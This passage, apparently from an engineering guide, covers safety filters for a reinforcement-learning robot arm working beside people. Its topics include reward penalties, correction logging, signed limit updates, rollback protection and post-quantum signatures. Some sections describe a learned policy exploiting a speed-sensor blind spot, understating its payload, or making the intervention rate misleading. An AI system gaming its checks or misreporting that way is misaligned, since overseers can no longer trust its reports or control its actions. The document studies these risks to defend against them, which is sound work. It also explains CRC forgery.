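A reinforcement learning policy learns from rewards by trial and error, so it has to try movements whose results nobody knows in advance. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated arm beside a simulated person. The first 5,000 actions were random and lasted up to a fifth of a second each. On a real bench, that could mean up to 17 minutes of random movement next to a worker, with only the safety system to prevent a collision. The policy also keeps changing as it learns, so an engineer can't test a finished version before it runs near the worker.

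Retraining elsewhere and reloading the result avoids both problems. A simulated arm can collide repeatedly without causing damage, and engineers can test one finished version before they load it. Kim and colleagues trained their controllers before the production run, with less than 20 minutes of real data per task. After seeing where the first versions failed, they added corrective demonstrations, which totaled only 16 seconds for inserting cables.

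The drawback is that if a policy is trained without the check, the check first applies to it when the robot is working. The training computer therefore needs a copy of the check with the same limits. The bench's overnight run needs one too, even though it trains on the arm's own recordings.

### A policy that leans on the speed cap

Suppose the reward for each movement equals the speed the arm actually reaches, in metres per second, and the check caps that speed at 0.5. A policy that proposes 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, so training pushes it to propose higher speeds. Proposals of 0.5, 0.8 and 3 all get a reward of 0.5, so training does not push proposals above the cap back down.

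Random exploration pushes the proposed speeds even higher. If the proposals scatter around the cap of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, half of them fall below it and the average executed speed is 0.46. Moving the average proposal to 0.7 puts nearly all of them above the cap and raises the average executed speed to 0.499, which earns the policy more reward.

This is harmless while the cap works. But if the check fails, or somebody moves the policy to a cell with a cap of 1.0, the arm will immediately move at about 0.7 m/s, a speed it has never practised at.

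Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem action aliasing. A safety filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same safe command, so they all earn the same reward. Many learning methods use a critic, a second network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. Markgraf and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate critic gives all those proposals the same estimate, so training has no direction in which to improve. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, saw this stall 4 of 10 training runs in simulation.

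The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

reward = executed speed − w × (proposed speed − executed speed)²

With a penalty weight of w = 1, a proposal of 0.8 earns 0.5 − 0.09 = 0.41, so 0.5 is again the best proposal. If the proposals still scatter by 0.1, the best average proposal is about 0.59 with w = 1 and about 0.48 with w = 10, so the designer has to choose w with some care. Adding a penalty on corrections ended the stalls in Kushwaha and Biron's runs.

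### What the penalty costs

A penalty teaches the policy to stay within the check's limits even where they are stricter than safety requires. Suppose the check has to allow for large errors from a poor scanner, so it caps the arm at 0.3 m/s where 0.5 m/s would be safe. The penalised policy learns to propose 0.3 m/s. When the integrator fits a better scanner and the cap rises to 0.5 m/s, the policy stays slow until someone retrains it, whereas an unpenalised policy would speed up at once.

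The penalty can also teach the robot to avoid its job. If a handover earns 1 point and the check corrects 30 commands during it at 0.05 points each, the robot scores higher by keeping the bracket. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) shows how narrow the useful range of penalties can be. In a simulated task with a small mobile robot, a fixed penalty of 0.01 per intervention changed nothing. At 0.1, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else, and its performance dropped sharply.

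Simple checks can be very cautious. In the simulations for *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, a rule that stopped the arm whenever anyone came within 1.17 m of its base let it cover only 6.8% of its unrestricted path. A constant speed cap of 0.25 m/s let it cover 38.5%. Under the first rule, a learning robot would spend most of its time standing still, and a penalty on interventions would punish it for working near people at all.

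*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a safety filter can still reach the best safe policy, assuming the filter intervenes only when a command would carry the robot out of the largest possible safe set. A check with worst-case margins for speed, payload and measurement error intervenes earlier, so the proof doesn't cover it. For the bench, it seems wise to reduce unnecessary corrections first and then add a small penalty.

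### Learning from the proposed or the executed action

When the safety check lowers a proposed speed, such as from 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s, training could use either the proposed speed or the executed one. Training on the proposed speed treats the check as part of the robot's surroundings. The robot may learn that proposing 0.8 m/s completes a handover in two seconds, but that result depends on the check having slowed the arm to 0.5 m/s. If the cap later rises to 1.0 m/s, the arm will be able to move at 0.8 m/s, but the policy will have learned the value of that speed from slower movements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends using the executed action to train the critic, the part of the system that estimates how good each action is.

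That choice introduces its own error, because the critic learns nothing about proposals beyond the limit. Markgraf and colleagues show that when the training signal passes through the filter to the policy, it loses any part that points straight at the limit. For example, the earlier filter cut the gripper's speed towards the virtual wall from 0.3 to 0.24 m/s. Training through that filter can still show whether moving faster along the wall helps, but it gives the policy no signal to lower the proposed approach speed.

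In experiments, Markgraf and colleagues found that this lost signal hurt learning more than the flat critic did. With a suitable extra penalty, training on executed actions matched or beat the other method in a range of tasks. The choice between the two methods makes no difference for algorithms that estimate the value of situations instead of individual actions. Kushwaha and Biron found that a critic trained on executed actions still stalled, so changing the recorded action doesn't replace the penalty.

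*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed action to train the policy, with a penalty on the correction, and the executed action to learn how the robot moves. The bench's log should likewise keep both the proposed and executed speeds, along with the limit in force at the time. If the overnight run imitates recordings instead of using rewards, it should copy the executed speeds, because copying the proposed ones would train the next policy to rely on the cap too.

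### Practising with the check switched on

A safety filter can make a robot safer but worse at its job. In *SAGE* (2026), simulated robots carried a payload together. Adding a filter cut collisions from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand steps but lowered the success rate from 67.3% to 59.3%. Changing the training method while keeping the filter raised the success rate to 71.0% and cut collisions to 0.5 per thousand steps.

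Corrections lower the success rate partly because they take the robot to places its training never covered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this on a real Franka arm, using policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They kept the number of demonstrations the same but varied the paths, for example by curving them or shifting them left or right. Together with a filter, this raised the share of attempts that were both safe and successful from 0% for the ordinary policies to as much as 90%. The hazards were obstacles, and a worker who moves during the correction would be harder to handle.

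In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found that practising with the filter also improved performance in simulation and on a small real drone, compared with adding the filter only after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses using the same filter in training and at work, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Any change to the limits should therefore also go into the training computer's copy of the filter before the next run.

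### Arms that learned to work near people

The arm in Thumm and Althoff's study had to stop before a person could reach it, which rules out a handover. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated practice tasks, added a mode that slows the arm to 5 millimetres per second before contact. In *ContactRL* (2025), Mulkana, Yu and colleagues instead trained an arm to touch people gently while taking small objects from their palms.

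| Experiment | Robot and people | Collisions or contact force | Task success | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumm and Althoff, random targets | Simulated six-joint arm; recorded movements of a person | No dangerous collisions, against about 20% of episodes without the safety layer | About 65% with or without the layer | Rate not given |
| Thumm and colleagues | Simulated Schunk arm with recorded human movements; then a real arm | Safety layer stops the arm before contact | Real arm reached its targets consistently | 2.5% of steps, up to 7.5% early in training |
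| Mulkana and colleagues | Real UR3e; 12 people and 360 trials | Below 10 N in every trial | 87% in simulation | Rate not given |
| Kim and colleagues | Real two-armed cobot; production workers | No contact forces given | 322 of 324 cable operations | Slowed or paused when workers approached |

Thumm and Althoff's safety layer checked the arm 250 times a second, while the policy chose a new action about five times a second. The safety layer assumed the person could move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. In about 10% of episodes, the recorded person walked into the stopped arm, which counted as a safe collision. Most of the other failures happened because the person blocked the way.

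In a second task, the person stood on the arm's direct route. Without the safety layer, the arm kept colliding, which ended each attempt early, and it never learned to reach its target. With the layer, it learned to go round the person. This is good evidence that a safety check can help learning as well as restrict it. But the simulation used a single recording, shifted by up to 20 cm in position and one second in time, so the policy may partly have learned one person's routine.

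In the follow-up by Thumm and colleagues, the program checked each proposed action in full before the arm started it. If the action would probably lead to a stop later, the program replaced it with a different safe action. Interventions fell to about 0.25% of steps, or one per 400-step episode instead of ten. Replacing the action with a random safe one did not reduce performance, while choosing a nearby safe one reduced it slightly. The trials on a real arm were a demonstration and did not provide comparable counts.

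Mulkana and colleagues included contact force in the reward. When they rewarded the arm only for reaching the object, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded their 50-newton limit. Adding a reward for gentle contact cut this to 13%. The final version also discouraged abrupt movements and large steps close to the hand, and cut it to 0.2%. They added a cap on the arm's kinetic energy only after training.

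That energy cap is less certain than the measured forces. It allows 0.30 joules, or about 0.80 m/s for an assumed moving mass of 0.93 kg. If the effective mass were 5 kg, the arm would carry 1.6 joules at that speed, more than three times the 0.49 joules that *A General Safety Framework* lists for blunt contact with a hand. The measured forces stayed low, mostly under 3 newtons. But in a separate set of 30 reaches, the arm ended within a centimetre of its target only half the time, and people in the handover trials sometimes adjusted their hands to complete the pickup. The participants knew to be careful, and a distracted worker might not make the same adjustments.

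Kim and colleagues' cobot, which did not learn during production, made 108 motors in about five hours and ten minutes, or one every 172 seconds. The normal cycle was 159 seconds, so pauses, slowdowns and other delays took about 8% of the time. That loss is acceptable at a station where a worker comes to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes, but the bracket bench has someone beside the arm all day.

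### The Fraunhofer safety envelope

Companies are also looking at putting several protections around a learned planner. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project the German research institute did for Hitachi, in which a simulated arm learned to move a workpiece to a target while a person entered its workspace in different ways.

The engineers started with a general list of ways AI software can fail and identified the ones that applied to this arm. They then added self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking mechanisms that operate while the arm is running. The institute calls these mechanisms together the AI Safety Envelope. The envelope surrounds the learned planner without changing how it is trained.

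In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each protection raised the share that ended safely, and combining them worked better than using any one alone. The envelope also stopped some movements that the planner would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable but gives no percentages for safety or success, so an outsider can't judge whether the added safety justifies the loss. The result supports using several different protections, but it is little help in estimating how many collisions would remain beside a real worker.

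### Building the limit into the actions

Another approach is to let the policy choose only from permitted actions. In the toy example, the policy could output a number between 0 and 1, which the software multiplies by 0.5 m/s. The resulting speed can't exceed the cap, and every change in the output changes the speed, so the flat region disappears.

A method called ATACOM extends this to more complicated limits. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by researchers who developed it, compares the method to keeping a point on a sphere by letting it move only along the surface. ATACOM represents the robot's limits as a surface and lets the policy choose only directions along it. A limit such as "stay on this side of the wall" is an inequality, so ATACOM adds a variable for the remaining distance to turn it into an equation.

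Real controllers update in steps, so the robot drifts off the surface. Suppose a gripper should follow a circle with a radius of 0.5 m at 1 m/s, but moves in a straight line between updates. After one second, it is about 4 mm outside the circle with updates every 4 milliseconds, or about 20 mm outside with updates every 20 milliseconds. ATACOM adds a correction that steers the robot back. In simulated air hockey, with a flat robot and a Kuka arm, violations of the limits were small but not zero.

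The developers also point out that avoiding danger at each step doesn't guarantee safety later. Prey can dodge every nearby predator and still end up surrounded. At the bench, two workers approaching from different sides could leave the arm with nowhere to go, so it would have to stop. The method can make learning easier, but it runs inside the learning software, so the protected check still has to test the result.

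### Whether a learner will find the blind spots

Training favours behaviour that earns more reward, including behaviour that does so because the check is wrong. Suppose the speed measurement reads 20% low when the elbow is folded. The check then allows a true speed of 0.625 m/s instead of 0.5, and a policy that earns more for faster handovers will tend to fold the elbow. Unlike a planted backdoor, this can happen without anyone intending it. Training could also lead a policy that reports its own payload to understate it.

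These examples are inferences from how rewards work. Experiments have shown a related but weaker result, that a check can fail when the policy changes. Kushwaha and Biron's filter used a model of how the robot moves, plus a safety margin meant to cover the model's error on 95% of steps. The margin did so for the policy that had collected the data, but for policies trained afterwards it covered the error on as few as 3% of steps on simulated drones.

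The cause was a lack of variety in the data. For one drone, the model had learned the wrong sign for the effect of one of the four motors. Collecting data with more varied commands raised coverage to between 88% and 96%. The new policies had moved differently from the policy that produced the model's training data, but they had not searched for errors in the model. Such errors matter only when the robot is close to a limit.

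Physical checks miss hazards outside the quantities they measure. *WAtcher* (2026) tested a check that covered joint positions, joint speeds, the table surface and collisions, using exact data from the simulated scene. Hazards still occurred in 60 trials. Combining the check with a learned monitor, while keeping the overall rate of rejected movements the same, reduced this to 36 trials. Most of the reduction came from fewer objects losing their support.

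The best reply to the worry about blind spots is that a conservative check on physical quantities leaves the policy little to exploit. If the sensors are on the protected side, the policy can't falsify a measured distance or change the walking speed the check assumes. Margins also absorb moderate errors. If 0.65 m/s would still be safe in the folded posture, the arm gains speed there without endangering anyone. A learned safety check has no such simple margin, and it may err on any possible camera image.

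This reply is convincing for speed and distance at the bench, as long as someone tests the measurements in the postures the new policy uses. Dropped parts still need the separate rule for opening the gripper.

### Signs to log

The protected side should count how many commands it checks and how many it corrects, because the learning software's own reports can't be trusted. At 50 commands a second, an eight-hour shift produces 1.44 million commands. If the protected side corrected 0.25% of them, it would record 3,600 corrections, enough to reveal even a small change in that rate from one shift to the next.

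The correction rate normally falls as a policy learns. Thumm and colleagues saw this on their robot arm, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes the same pattern for a drifting car, with heavy corrections early in training and fewer later. A rising rate after retraining therefore deserves attention. The policy may be commanding more motions that would exceed the limits, but a dirty scanner or more people near the bench could also raise the rate. Recording the payload, the limit in force and the worker's distance with each correction helps distinguish these causes.

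Proposals close to a limit are an earlier sign. A policy that always proposes 0.49 m/s never triggers the 0.5 m/s cap, so the intervention rate stays at zero even though almost no margin remains. The log should include the share of proposals within, say, 5% of each limit, alongside the same figure for the approved version of the policy.

Protective stops by the separate safety controller need closer investigation, because the check should normally have slowed the arm first. More stops could mean that the check uses a wrong measurement, runs too late or doesn't cover something the new policy does. A sensible response is to pause training and return to the approved policy until someone finds the cause.

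Penalizing the policy for corrections makes the intervention rate harder to interpret. The rate falls whether the policy learns to stay within the limits or to move into situations the check misjudges. To tell which happened, the engineer needs a measurement that neither the reward nor the check uses, such as an occasional recording of the arm's actual speed with a separate camera.

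## Changing the limits with authorisation

A safety limit that nobody could change would eventually be wrong. The bench may get a longer gripper or a heavier part, the integrator may move the bench to another cell, or someone may find a mistake in the original risk assessment. The protected hardware therefore has to accept new limits, but it is difficult to ensure that it accepts only the right ones.

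Suppose staff at the plant want the arm to hand over 8 kg castings as well as 3 kg brackets. The heavier part needs a lower speed limit (0.48 m/s for contact with the chest) and a longer separation distance, so somebody has to write, approve and load a new row for the limits table.

### From proposal to working robot

1. The production manager proposes the change in writing, with the old and new values side by side. A jump from 250 to 2,500 is easier to notice when both numbers are on the page.
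2. The integrator reassesses the risk. This means recalculating the limits and looking again at the assumptions behind them, such as where the casting could trap a hand and whether the gripper can hold it during hard braking.
3. Two people sign the new settings file, and at least one of them has no responsibility for output. The file contains the limits, their units, a version number and the robot's serial number. Without the serial number, a file for a fenced arm across the hall would load at the bench with a perfectly valid signature.
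4. Someone loads the file while standing at the robot and turns a key switch wired to the secure world. A thief with stolen signing keys then can't finish the job over the network.
5. The enclave verifies the signatures, the serial number and the version. It also compares each value with a built-in ceiling, because a signature doesn't correct a typing error.
6. The enclave stores the new table and raises its version counter.
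7. The robot restarts with its motors off and its gripper empty, and waits for a person to enable motion. A new limit should never take effect halfway through a movement.
8. The integrator measures the result with a real casting. At 0.48 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 m/s², the arm should stop within about 94 mm. If it needs more, the assumed braking was wrong.
9. The protected side logs the old and new values, the signers, the person at the robot and the measurement.

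The new limits are already active during the measurement, so nobody should work beside the arm until the measurement passes. The enclave can enforce this by keeping the arm at a very low speed, except during a supervised test, until the integrator confirms the result.

The log needs protection too. *SoK*, the 2025 survey of humanoid security, cites research in which an intruder could delete log entries while they were still in the operating system's memory, and a remedy in which a separate device saves each entry as it occurs. A cheaper addition is to include in every entry a short code calculated from the previous one, so that the codes no longer match if someone removes an entry from the middle. Someone could still delete the latest entries, so a copy should go to a computer that the production manager doesn't control.

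### Checksums, keyed codes and signatures

Random damage to a settings file leaves a 32-bit checksum unchanged only about once in 4.3 billion cases, but an intruder can match a checksum on purpose, as the 2017 attack on the UR arms demonstrated. The most common type, the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), has a property that makes matching it easy. If x is the file and d marks the bits that someone flips, then

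crc(x ⊕ d) = crc(x) ⊕ L(d)

where ⊕ combines two strings of bits by marking the places where they differ. L(d) depends only on the flipped bits, and the effects of two separate changes combine in the same way. An intruder who raises the speed limit can therefore look for a second change, in four unused bytes, with the same L. The two effects cancel and the checksum stays as it was. Finding the second change means solving 32 simple equations in 32 unknowns, which takes a laptop well under a second.

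A cryptographic hash removes this shortcut because it is a longer code, designed so that nobody can find two files that produce the same one. But an intruder who can rewrite the file can also rewrite a hash stored beside it.

A keyed code, or message authentication code, is calculated using a secret key. An intruder without the key can only guess, and has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing a 128-bit code. But the same key both creates and verifies the code, so every robot that can verify a settings file also holds the key needed to forge one. If a maker uses one key for a thousand arms, a thief who extracts it from one arm can forge settings files for all of them.

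A digital signature avoids this weakness because the private key stays with the person who approves changes, and the robot holds only the public key. A valid signature shows that someone used that private key to sign exactly these settings, but not that the risk assessment was sound or that the key's owner was free from pressure to sign.

| Code | What a forger needs | Good use at the bench |
|---|---|---|
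| 32-bit checksum | The formula and four spare bytes | Catching damaged memory and bad transfers |
| Keyed code | The secret key, which is inside the robot | Frequent checks within one robot, with a key no other robot shares |
| Digital signature | The private key, which is kept elsewhere | Approving new limits |

### Blocking old settings that were once valid

Issuing new settings doesn't invalidate the signature on the old ones. Suppose version 7 of the settings allowed the arm to move at 1.0 m/s close to the worker, and the integrator then found a mistake and issued version 8 with a limit of 0.5 m/s. A manager who wants the arm to move faster again could reload version 7 from a backup, and an intruder could do the same without stealing a signing key.

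A version counter blocks this kind of rollback. The enclave stores a number that can only go up, and it accepts a file only if the file's version is exactly one higher. With the counter at 8, it rejects version 7. If it turns out the old values were right, the signers can approve them again as version 9, which leaves a record of the decision.

The counter must be stored where an intruder can't restore it from a copy. If it shares ordinary flash memory with the settings, someone can save the whole memory in March and write it back in June, restoring the old count along with the old settings. Some chips build the counter from tiny fuses, each of which can blow only once. These are hard to reset, but at one change a month, 64 fuses would last just over five years.

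If the power fails after the enclave raises the counter but before it stores the new table, the robot has no valid settings. It is safer to write version 9 into a spare slot, verify the copy, and only then raise the counter. At start-up, the enclave uses the slot whose version matches the counter, so an interruption leaves the robot with either the complete old table or the complete new one.

The program that performs the check also needs a counter, because an old version may contain a flaw that a later version fixed. *SoK* describes an update scheme by Plappert and Fuchs in which a TPM protects the keys and the start-up code enforces the signature and version requirements. The scheme added only kilobytes of data to each update.

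### What attestation adds

The procedure so far lets the robot decide which settings to trust. Attestation lets somebody else find out which settings the robot is actually using. At the bench, the line's supervisory computer could ask before it permits automatic operation. It sends the robot a fresh random number, and the enclave replies with

signature(random number, hash of the check, hash of the limits, version)

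The private key for this signature is unique to that robot and never leaves its chip. The supervisory computer compares the two hashes with the approved ones. The random number prevents an intruder from replaying an earlier correct answer, and the robot's own key prevents another robot from answering in its place. *SoK* cites a similar use, in which computers in a robot's internal network had to attest with fresh random numbers before joining.

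Attestation is most useful in a factory with many robot arms, where it can reveal that one of them missed a correction. But an arm can still give a correct reply if its scanner is dirty, if someone has wired its drive around the check, or if the limit was wrong when the signers approved it. The reply also shows the arm's state only at the moment it is given.

### Comparing the values in memory

Verifying values when they are loaded doesn't protect them from later changes in memory. For humanoids, *SoK* recommends storing safety-critical parameters in signed files that software cannot alter, restricting which programs may access them, and adding a guard that compares the values in memory with the signed originals while the robot runs. If they differ, the guard triggers a fault. The survey bases this recommendation on Quarta and colleagues' attacks on the ABB controller and reports no test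 of all the measures together. It also cites a related system that verifies a keyed code over some of a robot's parameters in every control cycle and switches to a safe state if the code doesn't match.

The idea suits a table of limits particularly well because the table is small and should never change between authorised updates. It would also catch a limit that a failed memory cell had altered. A table of 50 rows with 20 four-byte values is 4,000 bytes. The check could compare the active row in every cycle and the rest once a second.

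Where the guard runs matters more than how often it runs. *SoK* suggests using Linux features to make files unalterable, but an intruder who controls the Linux kernel could switch those features off or give the guard false values. On the bench's arm, the signed original and the comparison should therefore both be in the secure world. If a separate safety controller enforces the limits, the guard has to read the values from that controller, because the copy in the enclave can be correct while the controller's values are wrong.

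### Who should hold the keys

The robot's maker probably has the best equipment for guarding a key, but it has never seen the bench and can't judge whether 0.48 m/s is right there. Its key is also the most attractive to steal if it unlocks the limits on every arm the company has sold. *SoK* lists theft of signing keys from the automated systems that build software as a way to distribute malicious updates that look legitimate.

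The integrator made the risk assessment and understands the numbers. But integrators are often small firms that move on to other projects, and a plant that has to wait a week for a signature will look for a way round it. The employer is always there and knows when the work changes, but it also gains directly from a faster arm.

Splitting the authority among several parties seems better than giving it all to one. The maker's key can sign the check program and set the ceilings, but not the limits below them. To allow a change to those limits, the enclave can require any two of three keys, held by the integrator, the employer's safety department and an outside party such as an inspection body. A thief with one key then can't change a limit, and if a key is lost, the other two holders can still make changes and sign a replacement. The list of valid keys needs its own version counter, or an intruder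 could bring back a cancelled key by reloading an old list.

This works only if different people hold the keys. If all three are on memory sticks in the production manager's drawer, the manager can authorise a change alone.

Losing a key is not immediately dangerous, because the arm keeps its old limits, which stay suitable until the tool, the part or the layout changes. It is more serious if the maker closes and the only key for the check program is lost, because nobody can then repair a newly discovered flaw. Buyers can ask for an agreement that places the key with a third party, who releases it if the company fails. Another option is a physical reset inside the locked cabinet that erases the limits and all the keys. The arm then cannot move until a new owner installs new keys and goes through the whole procedure, so the reset also makes resale possible. An intruder who opens the cabinet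 could use the reset too, but this would be noticed because the arm would stop working.

### Repairs and urgent corrections

Locked settings complicate repairs. A replacement joint may have a different sensor offset and slightly different brakes, so the repairer has to load new calibration data. If only the maker can sign that data, the maker decides who may repair the robot and at what price, but if anyone can load it, calibration tampering becomes easy again. One compromise is to let the employer's safety department authorise calibration data with its own key, keep the data separate from the limits, and restrict the robot to low speed until someone has measured its position and stopping distance.

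Urgent corrections call for a different route. Suppose the arm bruises a worker on a Saturday night and the integrator can't sign anything until Monday. The shift supervisor should be able to slow the arm at once, and no signature is needed for that if the enclave calculates

speed limit = min(signed limit, local limit)

The supervisor can set the local limit to any value, but the limit in force never exceeds the signed one. For separation distances, the enclave takes the larger value instead. An intruder could misuse the local limit to make the arm very slow, which would be a nuisance but would not endanger anyone's hand. Some settings have no safe direction of change. A lower stored payload, for example, permits a higher speed, so the supervisor should not be able to change payload data this way. If the supervisor isn't sure that a lower speed solves the problem, the arm can stay off until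 Monday.

### When the mathematics ages

A robot arm installed in 2026 may still be in use in 2040, and its signature scheme must stay secure for that long. RSA, an old and widely used scheme, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Events in 2026 have cast doubt on the security of its shorter keys.

In September, researchers forged a signature for a 1,024-bit RSA key without recovering the key. According to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, the technique also lowers the estimated security of longer keys in some uses. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, further reduced the computation needed to attack 1,024-bit keys. According to Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов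 ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, two agents repeated the September forgery with 391 years of work for a single processor core instead of 1,380. Spread over many cores, this took 3.2 days instead of five months. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation, and the agents used a software stand-in for the signing device.

How much this threatens a robot depends on how its owners sign. The forger must first get the signing device to process about four billion requests that the forger has chosen. A server that signs 1,000 requests a second without human approval would get through them in 46 days. If a person had to approve each request by pressing a button, at a rate of one a minute, it would take 7,600 years. The attack as described also fails if the device calculates the hash of each message itself.

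Factoring the key needs no access to the signing device. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million in computing. The DeepMind work includes a method that would in theory make each further key about 30 times cheaper, after preparation that costs roughly as much as breaking one key. Antipov notes that nobody has implemented it. Few people would spend $30 million to speed up one bracket arm, but a maker's key that controls every arm of a model is a more plausible target. Any robot that still relies on a 1,024-bit key should get a new key. Neither line of work broke 2,048-bit keys in practice.

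The December announcement is harder to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so an integrator can't tell whether a particular robot uses one of them. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, the newer schemes that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. But the weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a robot that uses an affected algorithm would need a different one, not just corrected code. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027.

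A robot arm with one public key burned permanently into its chip couldn't switch to quantum-resistant signatures. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* gives fixed public keys as an example of a case where replacing signatures is as urgent as replacing encryption. The US National Security Agency has advised operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and identify which equipment they can't patch. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the advisory treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than its strength. The advice isn't addressed to factories, but it fits a machine with a working life of fifteen years.

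The new schemes may need replacing as well. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an AI model found the weakness in about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme. ML-DSA, the signature standard that many robots will probably move to, is much harder to attack. Anthropic also published a quantum attack on ML-DSA, separate from the December findings, but Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The panel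 of cryptographers who reviewed it expects others to improve it, and recommends combining schemes built on different mathematics.

For the bench, combining the two schemes means the enclave accepts new limits only if each signer has signed them under both, so a forger has to break both schemes.

The signature scheme is best replaced while it is still sound, because the key holders can then use it to sign the new scheme's public keys, and the robot can safely accept them. Once somebody can forge the old signatures, an intruder can send the robot new keys in the same way, so someone has to visit each arm to install the keys safely. After the replacement, the robot has to stop accepting the old scheme. Replacing the scheme is harder in the start-up code, because part of that code is permanent. A maker can prepare for this by building in two schemes, with a one-way switch that can turn off either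 one.

### The cost on a small controller

Post-quantum signatures take up more room than the older ones. These are the sizes in bytes, with the smallest standard version of each post-quantum scheme's signature:

| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 32 | 64 |
| RSA-2048 | Factoring | About 256 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-44 | Lattices | 1,312 | 2,420 |
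| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 32 | 7,856 |

On a classic CAN bus, the network inside many machines, a message carries at most eight bytes of data, so an Ed25519 signature takes 8 messages and an ML-DSA-44 signature takes 303. One signature from each of the two post-quantum schemes comes to 10,276 bytes, more than twice the size of the limits table they protect. A slow serial cable at 115,200 bits per second still delivers both in about 0.9 seconds, which is negligible in a procedure that includes a new risk assessment. Permanent memory is scarcer, but the chip can store a 32-byte hash of a long public key there and keep the key itself in ordinary flash.

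Processing time is modest too. Optimised code on a small Arm microcontroller verifies an ML-DSA-44 signature in very roughly 1.5 to 2 million clock cycles, or 15 to 20 milliseconds at 100 MHz. That is several 4-millisecond cycles of the motion check, which is another reason to verify signatures only while the arm is at rest. Creating signatures takes longer, but the signers do that on their own equipment. The checks that run during motion can keep using keyed codes, because these rely on symmetric cryptography, which Google describes as unaffected by the quantum threat to RSA.

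Working memory may be the tightest constraint. Verifying an ML-DSA signature takes from a few kilobytes to a few tens of kilobytes, depending on how the programmer trades memory for speed, and an enclave on an older microcontroller may not have enough. A buyer who expects to keep a robot arm until 2040 should ask about the enclave's memory before buying, because nobody can add memory to the chip later.

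## Testing the separation and getting it approved

Before anyone works beside the arm, the integrator needs evidence that software outside the protected side can't push the arm past its limits. For these tests, a program can replace the learned policy and send the worst commands the tester can devise through the same connections. If the limits hold against that program, they should also hold against later policies, so the integrator doesn't have to repeat all the tests after every training run.

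*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to ensure that users can test a machine's safety functions and to supply any special equipment they need to do so.

### Seven tests at an empty bench

Nobody stands within reach of the arm during these tests. The contact test comes last, so that the gripper hits a force gauge only after the speed limit and the brakes have passed their tests.

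| Test | What the tester does | Pass | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write to the limits | Tries to change them from the main computer through memory, files, network, USB and pendant | The safety controller's own values stay the same, and the log records every attempt | A value changes, or the arm moves faster than the displayed value allows |
| 2. Crash and overload | Kills the policy, crashes Linux, floods memory and network, and slows the clock while the arm moves at 1 m/s | The check meets its deadlines, or the arm stops within 162 mm | The arm carries on with its last command, or the timing record contains runs of late cycles |
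| 3. Extreme commands | Sends speeds just over the limit, huge numbers and meaningless values from every connection | The measured speed stays within the limit | The motors receive a command that the check never approved |
| 4. Lost inputs | Unplugs, freezes and delays each sensor, then cuts the network and the power | The arm stops within the time assumed in the distance formula, and the gripper stays closed | The arm keeps its speed as a dummy approaches, or the part falls |
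| 5. Injected faults | Flips stored bits, stops a clock, dips the supply voltage and disconnects one channel | The limit still holds, or the arm stops | The arm moves under a wrong limit and no alarm sounds |
| 6. Stopping distance | Stops a warm, outstretched arm from top speed with its heaviest part | Every stop is shorter than the stored distance, with room to spare | A stop is too long, or the distances grow as the brakes heat up |
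| 7. Contact force | Drives the gripper into a force gauge wherever it could hit or trap someone | Force and pressure stay within the limits for that part of the body | The peak is too high, or the gripper keeps pressing afterwards |

The 162 mm in the second test allows for a 12-millisecond watchdog timeout and 150 mm of braking. These figures will differ for other arms.

For the first test, the tester should have full administrator rights on the main computer, because an intruder may obtain them. Attempts to change the limits should include loading old settings files that have valid signatures, and writing to memory from devices such as network cards, some of which can reach it without going through the processor.

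A faulty test can make the limits appear secure. For example, if the tester's program writes to the wrong address, every attempt to change them will fail. The tester can guard against this by first lowering a limit through the authorised procedure and confirming, with a separate camera, that the arm slows down. The tester then knows which value controls the motion.

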